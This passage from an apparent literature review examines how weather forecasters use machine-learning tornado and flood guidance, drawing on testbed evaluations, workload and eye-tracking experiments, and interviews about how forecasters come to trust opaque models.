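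This is an exploratory study, with six pairs and one replay, and Heinselman and colleagues say that their participants don't represent forecasters in general. The participants also pointed out that people in a simulation expect something to happen and don't feel the pressure of a real warning. Both problems affect most testbed research and could make people more willing to issue a warning than they would be at work.

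*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2022) surveyed forecasters about the scientific and social influences on tornado warnings. According to Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, the survey found that forecasters relied heavily on paired inbound and outbound winds in the velocity data, and that they differed in the thresholds they considered sufficient for a warning.

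### How forecasters used TORP in 2021

In spring 2021, 18 forecasters tried TORP together with the New Mesocyclone Detection Algorithm (NMDA), which detects rotation through the depth of a storm. NMDA uses set thresholds instead of machine learning and gives a yes or no instead of a probability. *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the evaluation.

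Sixteen of the participants came from the National Weather Service and had 2 to 29 years of experience with warnings. The other two were instructors who trained meteorologists for the US Air Force. The organizers chose the Weather Service forecasters mainly by their stated reasons for wanting to take part, so they were probably more interested in new tools than most of their colleagues. The participants worked remotely in pairs and used the algorithms on live storms and on replays from places such as New York, Indiana and Oklahoma. The replays included isolated rotating storms and squall lines, where tornadoes tend to be brief and hard to anticipate.

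Many forecasters used TORP to pick out storms to examine. Its icons change color with the probability, so a forecaster could rank the storms at a glance and decide which to examine first. Sometimes it led them to examine a storm earlier than they otherwise would have. Similarly, eight of the 18 said NMDA had made them consider a warning for a storm they wouldn't otherwise have noticed, and another four answered "maybe".

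Forecasters also said they would consider TORP as a tie-breaker when they were unsure whether to issue a tornado warning, add a tag about the tornado's expected impact, or end the warning. Some were comfortable issuing a warning mainly because of TORP in certain situations, but many others stressed that they would still make the decision themselves.

Forecasters most often reported greater confidence as a benefit, and 94% agreed that TORP provided it in warning situations. NMDA helped less with isolated rotating storms, where the base data had already convinced them, and more with squall lines and marginal storms. Seeking help with difficult cases makes sense, but the algorithm may also find them difficult because it works from the same radar.

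One squall-line replay shows how guidance can shift from a safety net to a reason to warn. A forecaster missed a weak tornado early on and learned of it only from a report. TORP had given the storm's rotation a high probability compared with others in the area, but the forecaster hadn't acted on it. When a new area of rotation later reached 40% to 45%, the same range as the earlier one, the forecaster issued a warning, and a tornado followed 10 to 12 minutes later. The forecaster said they would have waited for more evidence without TORP.

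The warning succeeded, but one earlier tornado at 40% to 45% is a poor basis for choosing a threshold. If the first storm had produced nothing, the same forecaster might have learned to ignore 40%, with no better justification. Pence, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, wrote in his notes on a 1997 workshop that someone may get lucky and warn correctly while misunderstanding the situation.

### Whether the added confidence was justified

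After each case, the organizers asked whether TORP had helped increase the lead time of tornado warnings, and 71% of the answers were "yes". Forecasters explained that with the algorithm's support, they didn't need to wait for one more radar scan.

This is a plausible way to gain several minutes, but the next scan might have shown the rotation weakening, and a forecaster who waited would then have avoided a false alarm. Whether acting earlier is better depends on how often that happens and how much the extra minutes help people reach shelter. The evaluation can't settle this because no comparison group worked the same storms without the algorithms. Sandmæl and colleagues designed it to gather feedback and improve the tools, and they don't present it as a test of whether warnings became more accurate. The 71% measures how often forecasters believed that TORP had helped.

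The forecasters' enthusiasm for TORP was also partly due to what they were comparing it with. All 18 said they would choose TORP over the old Tornado Detection Algorithm or no algorithm. But five had never used the old algorithm, and most of the rest used it rarely or never because of its false alarms. Improving on a tool that forecasters already ignore doesn't show that TORP adds much to what they can see in the base data.

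In some cases, the added confidence may have been partly unjustified. Several participants were reassured when TORP and NMDA marked the same feature, because they thought this made bad velocity data an unlikely explanation. But both algorithms detect rotation by applying the same kind of calculation to velocity data from the same radar, so one error in those data could trigger both. NMDA does add information by checking whether the rotation continues at higher levels.

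Participants complained most about false detections. Ground echoes produced many detections with probabilities of 0% to 20%, which forecasters could usually recognize and ignore. Errors in the velocity data, including those caused by large hail, were more serious because they tended to produce higher probabilities. An experienced forecaster can often spot hail contamination on the radar, but someone with less training may not. Even so, 64% of the ratings for TORP's handling of false alarms were "good" or "very good".

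For the third week, the developers added a slider that hid detections below a chosen probability. Most forecasters that week found it sufficient, but a few wanted the algorithm to filter out more detections itself. Either approach makes the screen easier to read but can hide the detection of a real tornado, which matters most to forecasters who rely on the algorithm to catch tornadoes they miss. Participants also wanted TORP to predict tornadoes as well as detect them, and its developers were assembling data from the hour before tornadoes for that purpose.

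### What forecasters mentioned while they were deciding

Gillespie and colleagues used recordings of what forecasters said as they worked, whereas surveys rely on forecasters remembering what influenced them. In 2017, nine forecasters tried the PHI system in a testbed, three in each of three weeks. One of the three was responsible for tornadoes and drew a moving hazard area, along with a curve showing their confidence in a tornado for each five minutes of the area's duration, usually an hour. The analysis covers two replayed cases, one near Topeka, Kansas, and one near Norman. This was a small student project with six sessions, and the participants were still learning the system.

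Across both cases, the researchers counted what forecasters mentioned in connection with their decisions:

| Evidence or guidance | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Radar reflectivity and velocity | 46 |
| Observations, such as storm reports | 33 |
| Signs of rotation | 23 |
| Warn-on-Forecast guidance | 22 |

The forecasters rarely mentioned ProbTor, ProbSevere's tornado probability. The counts of mentions fit the account from 1999, in which radar and reports came first, but they don't measure how much each source influenced a decision. A forecaster may talk at length about an ambiguous velocity image, then decide after a single glance at a probability and never mention the probability.

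The recordings show more clearly what forecasters used each kind of guidance for. Warn-on-Forecast simulates storms over the next few hours, so forecasters used it to judge whether a storm would last. In the second week's Topeka session, the forecaster issued a tornado advisory, a step below a warning, before any tornado had formed. The environment was favorable, the storm was already rotating aloft, and some simulated storms were still rotating later on. The guidance supported a view the forecaster had already formed from other evidence.

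Near Norman, the same kind of guidance helped keep a warning in force. After a report that a tornado had lifted, a researcher asked whether Warn-on-Forecast or ProbTor had affected the forecaster's next update. The forecaster replied that the guidance gave "no reason to drop the warning completely, though nothing's being observed". A second tornado followed and lasted 39 minutes. The decision was sound, although the researcher's question may have led the forecaster to credit the guidance more than they otherwise would have.

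In the third week, ProbTor rose to 9% for one storm, and the forecaster considered this enough for an advisory. Most people would not have considered it enough for a tornado warning, so a system with a lower level of alert lets forecasters act on probabilities that are too low for a warning.

Forecasters mostly anticipated when tornadoes would form, but were less accurate about how long the tornadoes would last. One tornado in the Topeka case stayed on the ground for 90 minutes. All three forecasters were highly confident that it would continue for at least 15 minutes, but none expected it to last as long as it did. The first week's forecaster, for example, considered cutting the duration of the hazard area to 30 minutes.

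### Comparing TORP with the warnings of 2018

In a 2025 student study, also preliminary, Holiday and colleagues compared TORP with all 2,010 tornado warnings from 2018, when forecasters didn't have access to it. They matched 1,722 of these warnings with a TORP detection at about the time of issue. The other 288 had no detection, because the rotation was too weak for TORP or because of problems with the radar data.

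About 35% of the matched warnings verified. Holiday and colleagues then tested the effect of counting only warnings above a certain TORP probability. A threshold of 30% kept about 80% of the verified warnings and raised the success ratio to about 40%. A threshold of 40% raised the success ratio slightly further but kept only about 60% of the verified warnings. They conclude that 30% to 40% is a good range for issuing warnings.

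The gain is less clear once misses count for more than false alarms. Of the 1,722 warnings, roughly 600 verified and 1,120 were false alarms. At these approximate rates, a strict 30% rule would have removed about 400 false alarms but also about 120 warnings for real tornadoes. With the *C*/*L* of 0.25 used earlier, each lost warning counts as much as three false alarms, so losing 120 would cancel most of the benefit. Some of those 120 storms would probably have crossed 30% on a later scan, and the forecaster would have issued a late warning instead of none.

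Much of the benefit was also available without machine learning. A threshold of 30 knots of rotational velocity, which forecasters can work out from the velocity display, kept about 70% of the verified warnings with a success ratio near 40%. TORP at 30% did only modestly better.

The study tested the thresholds only on storms that already had warnings, so it can't show whether TORP would have caught tornadoes that forecasters missed. Holiday and colleagues also caution against using their results to decide whether TORP outperforms the National Weather Service, since TORP gives no probability to weakly rotating storms. Forecasters did warn for some of those storms, and the 2021 participants who valued TORP as a safety net could not have relied on it for them.

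## What workload and eye-tracking experiments show

Surveys and recordings of what forecasters say only partly show how they decide. Human-factors researchers also use workload ratings, eye tracking, and questions asked during a simulated storm. Only a few such experiments have involved warning forecasters, and most of those did not include machine-learning guidance. These experiments are most informative about how forecasters cope with more information on the screen.

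### Measuring workload

Mental workload is how much attention a task demands from a particular person, so the same storm can be hard work for a novice and easy for an expert. Wilson (2017), in *Forecaster Warning Decision Making with Rapidly-Updating Radar Data*, explains that performance suffers when people have too little to do, because they become less alert, and when they have too much to do, because they can't process everything in front of them. A motivated forecaster can keep issuing good warnings by trying harder, so good warnings don't prove that the forecaster had attention to spare.

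The most widely used measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people usually fill in after a task. They rate six aspects of the work from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these aspects and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight. A forecaster might give these invented answers after a busy session:

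| Aspect | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 840 |

The overall score is 840/15, or 56. Some researchers leave out the weights, which would give 43 for the same answers, so scores from two NASA-TLX studies may not be comparable. There is also no agreed score above which a person is overloaded. Because the forecaster gives one set of ratings for the whole session, the score can be moderate even if ten minutes of the session were frantic.

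The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is a simpler scale with five levels, from "under-utilized" to "excessive", based on how much spare capacity people feel they have. It is quick enough to repeat every few minutes, but an evaluation that Wilson cites found that people did their main task worse when they had to give ratings while working.

### Following a forecaster's eyes

People look at a screen in short pauses, called fixations, which typically last about a quarter of a second and are separated by very fast jumps. The eye takes in information during the pauses and sees fine detail only within about 2° of the center of gaze. An eye tracker locates each fixation using infrared light and a camera. Wilson's tracker sat under the monitor and had an average error of about 5 mm on the screen, small enough to show which radar panel a forecaster was looking at and often which storm.

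Researchers usually divide the screen into areas, then count the fixations in each area and measure how long they last. A high count suggests that the information there was important or simply eye-catching, while long fixations suggest that it was engaging or hard to understand. This ambiguity would matter in a test of guidance, because a forecaster who stares at a probability could be finding it useful or confusing.

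Eye tracking relies on the assumption that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. That is roughly true, but laboratory studies find that attention moves slightly before the eyes do, and people can keep thinking about something after they look away. It also can't show what someone concluded. If a forecaster looks at a TORP probability of 60% and then issues a warning, the recording doesn't show whether they believed the number or had already made up their mind.

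Counts and durations don't capture the order in which people look at things, called the scanpath. Wilson compared scanpaths with an algorithm called MultiMatch, which aligns two people's sequences of fixations and scores their similarity in the shape, direction and length of the jumps between fixations, and in the position and duration of the fixations themselves. A high score means that two forecasters moved their eyes in similar ways, but the score doesn't measure whether they looked in the right places.

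### Asking what forecasters thought and knew

Researchers can use retrospective recall to learn why forecasters looked where they did, which an eye tracker can't record. After the session, the forecaster watches a video of their own screen and describes what they were seeing, thinking and doing at each point. This method depends on memory, and a forecaster who knows how the storm turned out may remember their reasoning as clearer than it was.

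Freeze probes test situation awareness more directly. Researchers stop the simulation and take away the weather display, then ask what has happened, what is happening and what will happen next. They score the answers against what occurred. But the interruptions disrupt the work, and the questions test what people can remember without the display. A forecaster who can always look up a rainfall value has little reason to memorize it, so a low score may partly reflect a sensible habit of looking values up.

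### Faster radar and warning performance

The largest experiments of this kind with warning forecasters come from the Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment (PARISE), which tests whether forecasters make better warnings when the radar updates more often. The series began with the 2010 replay described earlier, which involved six pairs of forecasters. In 2012, 12 forecasters, all with one-minute updates, warned of weak tornadoes a median of 20 minutes ahead, compared with about 8 minutes for similar tornadoes in the regions where they worked, but the experiment itself had no comparison group. In 2013, another 12 forecasters worked on hail and wind storms. Their median lead time was 21.5 minutes with one-minute updates and 17.3 minutes with five-minute updates.

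The 2015 experiment was bigger and better controlled. It included 30 National Weather Service forecasters from 25 offices in the Great Plains, with 1 to 27 years of experience. Each worked alone on nine replayed cases. Three had hail or wind, three had tornadoes as well, and three were "null" cases, two without severe weather and one with large hail but no tornado. The researchers divided the forecasters into three groups of ten and rotated the update speeds so that everyone worked on each type of case at all three speeds, with updates about every one, two or five minutes.

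| Result | 1-minute updates | 2-minute updates | 5-minute updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead time, all warnings | 17 min | 14.5 min | 13.6 min |
| Probability of detection, tornadoes | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| False alarm ratio, tornado warnings | 29% | 45% | 44% |

These results favor faster radar, but the overall difference in lead time was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Wilson then looked only at the first severe weather report in each case and left out two cases in which update speed had made little difference. The median lead times became 14.5, 10.5 and 5.5 minutes, and this difference was significant. First reports are sensible to examine because the first warning of the day is usually the hardest. But dropping two cases after seeing that they showed little effect tends to make the effect look larger and more certain than it is.

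The benefit of the extra scans varied by case. In a case with a cluster of rotating storms and a weak tornado, the median lead time was 7.5 minutes with the fastest updates and zero with the slowest. In the case with rotating storms but no tornado, only one of the ten forecasters with one-minute updates issued a tornado warning, compared with five of the ten with five-minute updates. But fast updates barely helped in a squall line with a tornado that lasted one minute. Only five of the 30 forecasters issued a tornado warning before the tornado formed. Sixteen issued one only after someone reported the tornado, and nine never did.

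PARISE provides evidence about information load, not machine learning. The forecasters saw reflectivity, velocity and one other basic radar product, and nothing on the screen estimated the chance of a tornado or suggested a warning. Faster updates gave them more of the data they already trusted and knew how to read. A machine-learning nowcast in effect gives them a ready-made conclusion, and they have to decide whether to believe it. The experiment can help predict whether forecasters will have time to look at another product, but not whether they will follow it when it is wrong.

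### Whether faster radar overloaded forecasters

Forecasters watched the video of their screen afterward and rated their workload for every five minutes of each case on the five-level scale. This avoided interrupting their work, but the ratings relied on memory. Each group's median rating was "relaxed" or "comfortable" in every case. Workload was somewhat higher with one-minute updates, and the three groups differed significantly in seven of the nine cases.

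Although the medians don't show it, 183 of at least 1,500 ratings were "high" or "excessive". Forecasters with one-minute updates gave about twice as many of these as forecasters at either of the other speeds, and they gave 16 of the 26 "excessive" ratings. When forecasters explained their high ratings, they most often mentioned the storms, for instance because there were several to watch or one was intensifying, followed by the work of issuing warnings. Software trouble caused five of the seven "excessive" ratings given with five-minute updates, and one forecaster gave three "excessive" ratings because they needed the bathroom.

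In group discussions at the end of each week, about a third of the forecasters said the one-minute updates had overwhelmed them at first. They had tried to look at every elevation angle of every scan and soon found they couldn't. Many learned to concentrate on the main threat. One "pushed hail aside" in the tornado cases and watched only the low-level velocity. This made the work manageable, but another forecaster pointed out that softball-sized hail over a town can matter more than a weak tornado in the countryside. Several regretted warnings they had issued after a storm briefly intensified, and recommended waiting to see whether a trend continued.

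The same thing could happen with a probability that updates every minute or two. A brief jump from 20% to 40% might prompt a hasty warning. PARISE didn't test this, and it also left out much of what makes a real shift busy. The forecasters had no colleagues to consult or share the work with, and fewer radar products to check than at their own office.

### How faster radar changed eye movements

Wilson first tried eye tracking on a single forecaster, who worked through a 39-minute replay of two storms. At first the forecaster looked mostly at reflectivity, to follow the growth of hail. Later, as he began to expect damaging winds from one storm, he looked more at the velocity panel. He looked at velocity more often than reflectivity only during the five minutes when he saw intense winds developing. His own account matched the recording, which suggests that eye tracking can detect a change in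 what a forecaster is thinking about.

The main eye-tracking study was part of the 2015 experiment. All 30 forecasters worked on one more case, an hour of slow-moving storms with hail and wind. Half received updates every minute and half every five minutes, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 12 forecasters in each group.

The two groups distributed their attention in much the same way. In the first five minutes, the median forecaster fixated on reflectivity 367 times with fast updates and 404 times with slow ones, and on velocity 94 and 111 times. Bowden, Heinselman and Kang found no significant difference between the groups over the full hour in their preliminary analysis of the same session, *Eye-Tracking Applications to Assess Impacts of Phased Array Radar Data*. The researchers had asked everyone to keep looking at the screen, so similar totals were likely whatever the update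 speed.

Forecasters with fast updates did look at velocity differently in the two minutes before issuing a second warning for the only storm in the case with reports of severe hail and wind. They looked less often, 28 times against 44, but for longer each time, 450 milliseconds against 367. Bowden and colleagues interpret the longer fixations as a sign of greater mental effort, but the forecasters could equally have found the faster velocity data more interesting.

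Scanpaths varied more, but Wilson found no direct link between update speed and scanpath similarity. Some comparisons between the groups were statistically significant, often because one or two people behaved unusually. The 12 forecasters in a group form 66 pairs, so a single person can lower 11 of the 66 similarity scores. The statistical test treats the scores as independent, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are.

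Eye-tracking recordings need an explanation from the forecaster. In two cases, forecasters looked back and forth between the radar and the warning software many more times than usual. One didn't think the storm was severe enough for another warning, but he kept rechecking the radar because a hail report had come in and his first warning was about to expire. The other was struggling with software that kept moving the corners of his warning polygon. From the eye movements alone, a researcher might have concluded that both were unsure about the storm.

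The groups may also have been so similar because the storms changed slowly and the main threat stayed the same for the whole hour. One forecaster with five-minute updates said the lack of faster data hadn't been a serious problem. A rapidly changing storm might have produced a larger difference.

### Automated polygons in a flash-flood experiment

*Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting* (Argyle, Gourley and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant to guidance because the researchers added an automated product to the screen. The 18 participants worked at forecast offices, river forecast centers and other National Weather Service centers. They averaged 19 years of forecasting experience, including nearly 15 with floods and river conditions.

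The participants looked at replays of flash floods from 2015 in New Jersey, Indiana and Kentucky. The screen had four panels:

- the radar mosaic, which updated every two minutes;
- the ratio of estimated rainfall to the amount thought likely to fill streams to their banks;
- the rarity of the rainfall, expressed as the average number of years between such events;
- simulated streamflow, divided by the area of land draining into the stream.

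Forecasters already used the first two products at work. The other two were still in development, so fewer participants would have known them.

For half of the tasks, software also drew white polygons on the streamflow panel around any area of at least 10 square kilometers where the rainfall ratio was 1.0 or more. The software applied a fixed threshold to one input and used no machine learning. The forecasters could have found the same areas from the colors on the rainfall-ratio panel, so the polygons directed their attention without giving them new information.

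Each forecaster worked through all three floods, with polygons available for only one half of each. They had up to seven minutes at a time to assess the situation before the researchers stopped the display and asked questions, such as which areas currently had conditions associated with flash flooding. The forecasters answered many of the questions by clicking on a blank map. They did not issue warnings, so the experiment measured their understanding of the situation and not their decisions.

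The polygons made almost no difference to situation awareness. The average score was 0.34 with them and 0.33 without (p = 0.83). Argyle and colleagues also found no significant difference when they looked separately at perceiving, understanding and anticipating the flood. They describe the scores as relatively low overall. Some participants were uncomfortable judging risk in unfamiliar parts of the country, which may have been one reason.

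Eye movements did change when polygons were available, with the average number of fixations per panel rising from about 123 to 148. Forecasters looked more often at the streamflow panel, where the polygons appeared, so they had clearly noticed the polygons. But neither the total time they spent looking at the four panels nor the pattern of their eye movements between panels changed significantly.

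Radar remained the main reference. On average, forecasters spent 65 seconds on the radar panel, 53 on streamflow, 44 on the rainfall ratio and 43 on rainfall rarity, though the difference between radar and streamflow was not statistically significant. Some said afterwards that they had used the radar to make sense of the less familiar products. This fits the earlier studies in which forecasters started from base data. A simpler explanation for part of the radar viewing time is that the radar image also changed more often than the others, and movement attracts the eye.

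The situation-awareness scores do not show that automation is safe. By a rough calculation from the averages and their spread, the data are compatible with a true gain or loss of about 0.05, or 15% of the average score. Participants were also told in training to treat the polygons as support and not as a definitive prediction, which Argyle and colleagues think may have kept them involved in the assessment. A busy forecaster who has used a tool for months may not stay as cautious.

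More importantly, the experiment was not designed to detect over-reliance. That would require comparing three cases: floods inside the polygons, floods outside them, and polygons where no flood occurred. If forecasters missed more floods outside the polygons than they did when no polygons were shown, that would be evidence that the automation caused omission errors. An average over all areas could hide this harm if the polygons helped elsewhere. Participants also had little opportunity to become dependent on the automation, because the polygons were visible only at the times they referred to and few participants were familiar with automation in forecasting.

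Argyle and colleagues also tested whether eye movements could replace the disruptive freeze probes. Forecasters who spent more time looking at the rainfall-rarity panel had slightly higher awareness scores, by about 0.06 for an extra 30 seconds. The number of fixations on radar did not significantly predict scores, and which flood the forecaster was working on mattered more than either measure. The full statistical model accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores after adjustment for its complexity. The paper's conclusion that fixation measures are appropriate indicators of situation awareness seems too strong, because knowing where a forecaster looked would still leave a large error in any estimate of how well they understood the flood.

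### Workload when forecasters manage automated hazards

Researchers have studied forecasters' workload with guidance partly based on machine learning in the probabilistic hazard information (PHI) experiments. *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020) reports on nine National Weather Service forecasters who tried the PHI system in spring 2016. They averaged about 14 years of warning experience. In each session, one forecaster handled tornadoes, another handled severe thunderstorms and a third handled lightning.

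The software outlined and tracked severe thunderstorms with ProbSevere, and lightning with a random forest. Forecasters could leave these hazard areas alone, change parts of them or take them over completely. Tornadoes had no automated guidance, so forecasters drew every tornado area themselves.

NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 46.6 out of 100 over the replayed cases, but the highest and lowest were 70.8 points apart. The main contributors to workload were using the automated guidance, the number of hazard areas, switching between displays, and working out probabilities in an unfamiliar system. The guidance also helped forecasters keep track of more threats than they could have without it. Both can be true because software that detects more hazards also gives the forecaster more to check.

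Updating hazard areas can take up much of a forecaster's session. In the nine recorded sessions that James and colleagues analyzed, lightning forecasters handled an average of 14.5 areas per session and spent 189 seconds on each update. At that rate, updating every area once would take about 46 minutes of a session that lasted 90 minutes to two hours. Tornado forecasters averaged 4.3 areas but spent 303 seconds on each update. Severe thunderstorm updates took about 163 seconds. The comparison can't isolate the effect of automation on update time, because tornado areas were also smaller and needed more precise placement.

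Two follow-up experiments in 2017 had somewhat higher scores. *Forecaster's Mental Workload While Issuing Probabilitistic Hazard Information (PHI)* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 53.7 for a newer version of the prototype and 58.2 for a version built into Hazard Services, the software intended for operational use. The forecasters, software and weather differed, and each experiment had only two or three participants a week for three weeks, so the higher scores don't show that the system was becoming harder to use. None of the scores was compared with a score for the same work without automation. James and Ling (2019) describe another round in 2018, with two forecasters a week and six scenarios for each pair.

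The forecasters' explanations are more useful than the scores. In both 2017 experiments, they tried to keep every hazard area up to date while leaving time to examine the radar. As the number of areas grew, they had less time for radar, went longer between updates and eventually lost situation awareness. The automated guidance sometimes lagged behind storms that were developing quickly, and forecasters using the prototype then had to take over the areas manually. The guidance could therefore require the most work when the weather was already demanding. Forecasters still used it as a first guess and to decide which storms to examine.

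Guidance could plausibly weaken the checks on its own errors in this way, since forecasters who are busy maintaining automated areas have less time to compare them with base data. But the evidence for a loss of awareness comes from forecasters' comments, and the researchers did not report freeze-probe scores that could confirm it. The PHI studies relied on questionnaires, discussions and screen recordings, and the eye-tracking studies by Wilson and by Argyle and colleagues did not use learned guidance, so none of them can show whether forecasters look at the radar before they accept a learned probability, or whether they stop doing so as the number of storms increases.

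## How forecasters come to trust or distrust opaque guidance

Whether a forecaster checks a machine-learning model's probability against the radar depends partly on how much they trust the model. Some of that trust forms away from the warning desk, when forecasters first hear about a model, read how its developers built it and try it on a few storms. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, studied this early stage by showing National Weather Service (NWS) forecasters a product they had never seen and asking them to think aloud.

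### Sixteen interviews about two new products

Between October 2021 and May 2022, the researchers held online interviews of about an hour and a half with 16 forecasters, each from a different office. The forecasters had 1 to 29 years of NWS experience, with a median of 16. Five were science and operations officers, who help bring new tools into an office and train colleagues on them.

Nine of the 16 forecasters looked at a neural network that sorts simulated storms into supercells (storms with a deep rotating updraft), squall lines and disorganized storms, with a probability for each type. The other seven looked at a random forest that predicts the probability of hail at least 1 inch across.

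Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead, so the forecasters in the study were not judging nowcasts. Someone preparing for tomorrow's storms can compare several models and wait for the next run, while a warning forecaster may have five minutes to decide. Applying the results to warnings is therefore an inference. It is most plausible for work that both kinds of forecaster do off shift, such as reading about a model and studying past events.

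Each forecaster first saw one slide of background and rated the product from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then used an information board with six virtual sticky notes, each leading to a slide about one aspect of the product. The forecaster moved each note to a panel marked "decrease", "no impact" or "increase" to show how the information affected the product's trustworthiness. At the end they rated the product again.

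The initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8 out of 10, and three of the seven hail forecasters declined to give one because they felt they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

### What raised and lowered trust

| Information on the board | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How developers trained the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
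| Verification (past accuracy) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Who the developers were | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The training row adds up to 14 instead of 16. Of the 94 judgments in the table, 71 were that the information raised trust and only three that it lowered trust.

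Forecasters gave varied reasons for trusting or distrusting a product, and the same fact could count either way. Several found it reassuring that people had labeled the storm-type model's training images by hand. But forecasters also saw the hand labeling as a source of uncertainty, because experts disagree about how to classify storms. The one person whose trust fell after reading about the training wanted a larger dataset covering more years.

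The verification statistics impressed nearly everyone, but two forecasters said they didn't have enough information to interpret them. Another read the hail results correctly but doubted that reading, because the model seemed to do well with low-probability events and, in this forecaster's experience, guidance usually doesn't.

Learning about the developers helped 11 of the 16, partly because the team included people with operational experience. That experience is a sensible reason to try a new product, but forecasters can't use it to predict which storms the product will get wrong.

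Forecasters disagreed most about the one slide that showed a possible weakness. The developers had trained the storm-type model on output from one weather model and then applied it to output from another. Two forecasters trusted it less for this reason. Three trusted it no more or less, though some of them noticed the same problem. The other four trusted it more, and one reason was that the predicted storm types appeared where they made sense. With only nine forecasters, it is hard to say how common it is for such a warning sign to reduce trust.

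The lopsided totals are hard to interpret because no comparison group saw poor verification or irrelevant information. If trust tracks quality, it should fall after a bad accuracy report about as readily as it rises after a good one, but the study didn't test this. Ratings might also rise simply because people feel more comfortable with a product after an hour of reading about it. Some participants may have wanted to be polite to interviewers who worked with the product's developers, although the developers took no part in collecting or analyzing the data. Cains and colleagues caution against using the counts as a checklist.

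### Trusting guidance because it agrees

Forecasters who gave medium or high initial ratings often explained that the output matched their conceptual model. One gave the storm-type product an 8 for this reason, but added that a mismatch wouldn't necessarily have meant the product was wrong.

Checking guidance for plausibility is a good first step, because a product that produces absurd storms deserves little trust. But when the guidance is right and the forecaster is wrong, the guidance will often look implausible to the forecaster. A forecaster who trusts guidance mainly when it agrees with them would rarely switch to it in those cases.

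Agreement with another product can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Some forecasters trusted the hail product more because it agreed well with the Storm Prediction Center's outlook, which they already used. But the hail product's developers had designed it to resemble that outlook, so the two were likely to agree to some extent. Forecasters were more excited about the storm-type product, because storm type is hard to predict and they had little other guidance on it.

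### Knowing how a model works and when it fails

A forecaster can know how a model works without knowing when it fails, or the reverse. One who has learned about TORP's decision trees may not know that TORP does worse in the western United States, while another may have heard about that weakness from a colleague but never about the trees.

Before the interviews, Cains and colleagues had the 16 forecasters rate 20 kinds of information or features as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning about new guidance and once for using it on shift. At least half rated these as essential:

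- **Both when learning and on shift:** the guidance's failure modes; its accuracy, alone and against other guidance; its input variables; comparison with observations; a way to interact with it and see the inputs behind a particular output.
- **Only when learning:** how the model derives its output; what data it learned from; why it works or fails; its predictions for past cases.
- **Only on shift:** comparison with similar guidance for the same time; how its forecasts have changed from run to run.

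Forecasters wanted to know both how a model fails and how it was derived. They wanted information about failures at every stage, but could mostly learn about the derivation in training. One said in the interview that a product's strengths and limitations mattered, "not necessarily how it was derived". Another would start using a model as soon as it performed well, without knowing what was in it, but a third wouldn't believe a black box until they had both understood it and seen it in action.

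Input variables belong partly to both categories, since a list of them describes how the model works and can also help a forecaster judge a particular forecast. One participant noticed a high supercell probability behind the main line of storms, where they wouldn't have expected a supercell, and wanted to check the inputs to find out why. Warning forecasters also need to know the inputs to avoid counting the same radar evidence twice.

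Knowing a product's inputs can also lead forecasters to check them less. One forecaster said that if they knew which atmospheric measurements a product combined, they wouldn't need to look at each one separately. This would save time but make the forecaster less likely to notice an error in one of the measurements.

Two of the 20 items, the weight of each input and the information most important to the model's output, came closest to explaining how the model calculates. Cains and colleagues list neither among the items that at least half the forecasters considered essential at either stage. This is a modest reason to put a list of known failures ahead of explanation graphics. But half the forecasters is eight people, so one or two different answers could move an item on or off the list. The item on why guidance "works or fails" also combines knowledge of the model's failures with knowledge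 of its calculation.

These answers show what forecasters think they need, which may differ from what would help them. The interviews did not test what would help. Researchers could test this directly by teaching one group of forecasters how a model works and another group when it fails, then comparing how often each group switched to correct guidance and rejected wrong guidance.

### How much a forecaster can learn from a few storms

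Even forecasters who gave high final ratings weren't ready to rely on the products. One gave a final rating of 8 but wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further, and another said that using new guidance once or twice wasn't enough. Cains and colleagues describe three overlapping phases in which forecasters are introduced to a product, study it outside their forecasting duties, and watch how it performs in real weather. They directly observed only the first phase in the interviews.

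Over the years, forecasters build up what one called a "catalog or library" of which models do best in which situations. This is a good way to develop situation-specific trust, but it works slowly when the event is rare. Suppose a perfectly calibrated product gives each of five independent storms a 60% chance of producing a tornado. About 32% of forecasters who tried the product on five such storms would see two or fewer produce one, and could conclude that its probabilities were too high. Another 8% would see all five produce one and might think that 60% meant near certainty.

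A few cases can reveal obvious problems, such as output that arrives late or changes erratically between updates. But forecasters may find the few cases they have seen themselves more convincing than verification statistics.

Forecasters also have little time to gather this experience. Some said they went back to a tool after an event to see whether it would have helped. Learning this way takes little effort, but anyone who reviews only the days with severe weather will miss the tool's false alarms on quiet days.

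### What "explainable" and "trustworthy" mean to forecasters

Researchers who write about opaque models often distinguish interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand it directly, as with a short list of yes-or-no rules. It is explainable to the extent that a person can understand it using methods applied after training, such as a chart of the inputs that most affected a random forest's output.

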